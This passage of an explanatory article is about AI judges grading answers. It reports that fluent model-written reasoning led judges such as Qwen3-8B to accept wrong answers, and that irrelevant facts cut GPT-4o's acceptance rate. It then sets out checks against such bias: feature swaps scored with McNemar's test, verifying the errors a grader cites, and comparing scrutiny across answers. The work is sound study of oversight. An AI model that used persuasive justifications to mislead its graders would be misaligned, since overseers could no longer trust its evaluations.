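| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning made Qwen3-8B, a small model, accept most of the wrong answers. In one example that misled weak judges, the reasoning gave the wrong Green Day album for the song "21 Guns", followed by a coherent story about who appeared in its video.

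Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it rejected nearly half of the correct answers. Its d′, which measures how well a grader tells right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6, and DeepSeek's fell from 1.5 to 1.4. Both judges had mainly become stricter, which raises accuracy when three quarters of the answers are wrong. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the answers, its reasoning made every judge, including the strong ones, accept more of them.

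Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers hadn't changed. The reasoning came from the model that answered the question, not from a grader, but a supervisor or second judge who reviews a grader's reasons has much the same task as GPT-4o had here. They may accept a well-written justification for 290 more readily than a clumsy one for 490.

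### Checks that don't depend on trusting the reasons

An employer can find out whether presentation influences a grader without reading any reasons, by changing one feature and seeing whether the verdict moves. Some verdicts will change by chance, but chance should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. Arcuschin and colleagues used a standard test based on this idea, McNemar's test. If n₁ verdicts change in favour of the feature and n₂ change against it, then

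z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Suppose a developer adds headings to 200 answers, and a judge that passes or fails each one changes 40 of its verdicts. If 30 changes favour the headings and 10 go against them, z is 20/√40, or about 3.2, so the headings almost certainly matter. If the split is 22 to 18, z is only 0.6. The developer can then read the reasons in the 40 cases to see how often they mention the headings.

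A model judge can grade both versions of an answer, but a human grader might recognise the answer, so an employer would have to randomly assign the versions to different people and compare averages. The change must also preserve the answer's substance, which is hard to do. Arcuschin and colleagues had a program reject unsuitable variations, and it removed 42% of the features they had planned to test. A swap also cannot reveal the influence of a feature nobody thought to change.

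A swap shows that a grader is biased but not which verdict is right. To find that out, a reader can check the errors the grader claims to have found. Suppose a grader rejects the longer answer to the fruit sum and writes, "It says George has 90 pears, but 90 is only how many more pears than bananas he has." The reader can confirm that the answer contains this mistake by rereading the question and adding 90 to the 200 bananas, which gives 290 pears and 490 fruits in total. The verdict is then right, even if something else first made the grader suspicious.

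Now suppose the marker prefers the longer answer because it "shows a deeper understanding of percentages". The reader can't find a line that would prove this true or false. The marker could have said the same about the shorter answer because it goes straight to the point. The reader can only ask for more detail, such as which step shows the understanding and whether it is correct.

A true statement about an answer may still be too trivial to justify the verdict. If the marker rejects the 490 answer because it misspells "bananas", the quotation is accurate and the error is real, but the misspelling has nothing to do with the sum. The reader should also check whether the winning answer has the same fault.

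Checking that the errors a grader cites are real can miss a bias in which answers the grader reads closely. Suppose a grader marks 100 plain answers and 100 formatted ones, and 40 of each contain a serious mistake. The grader works through every plain answer but accepts half of the formatted ones after a glance, and so finds 40 mistakes in the plain answers and about 20 in the formatted ones. Every mistake the grader cites is real and easy to verify, yet the plain answers appear twice as likely to be wrong. Detecting this bias requires a comparison across answers, such as adding formatting to some of the plain ones and seeing whether their verdicts change.
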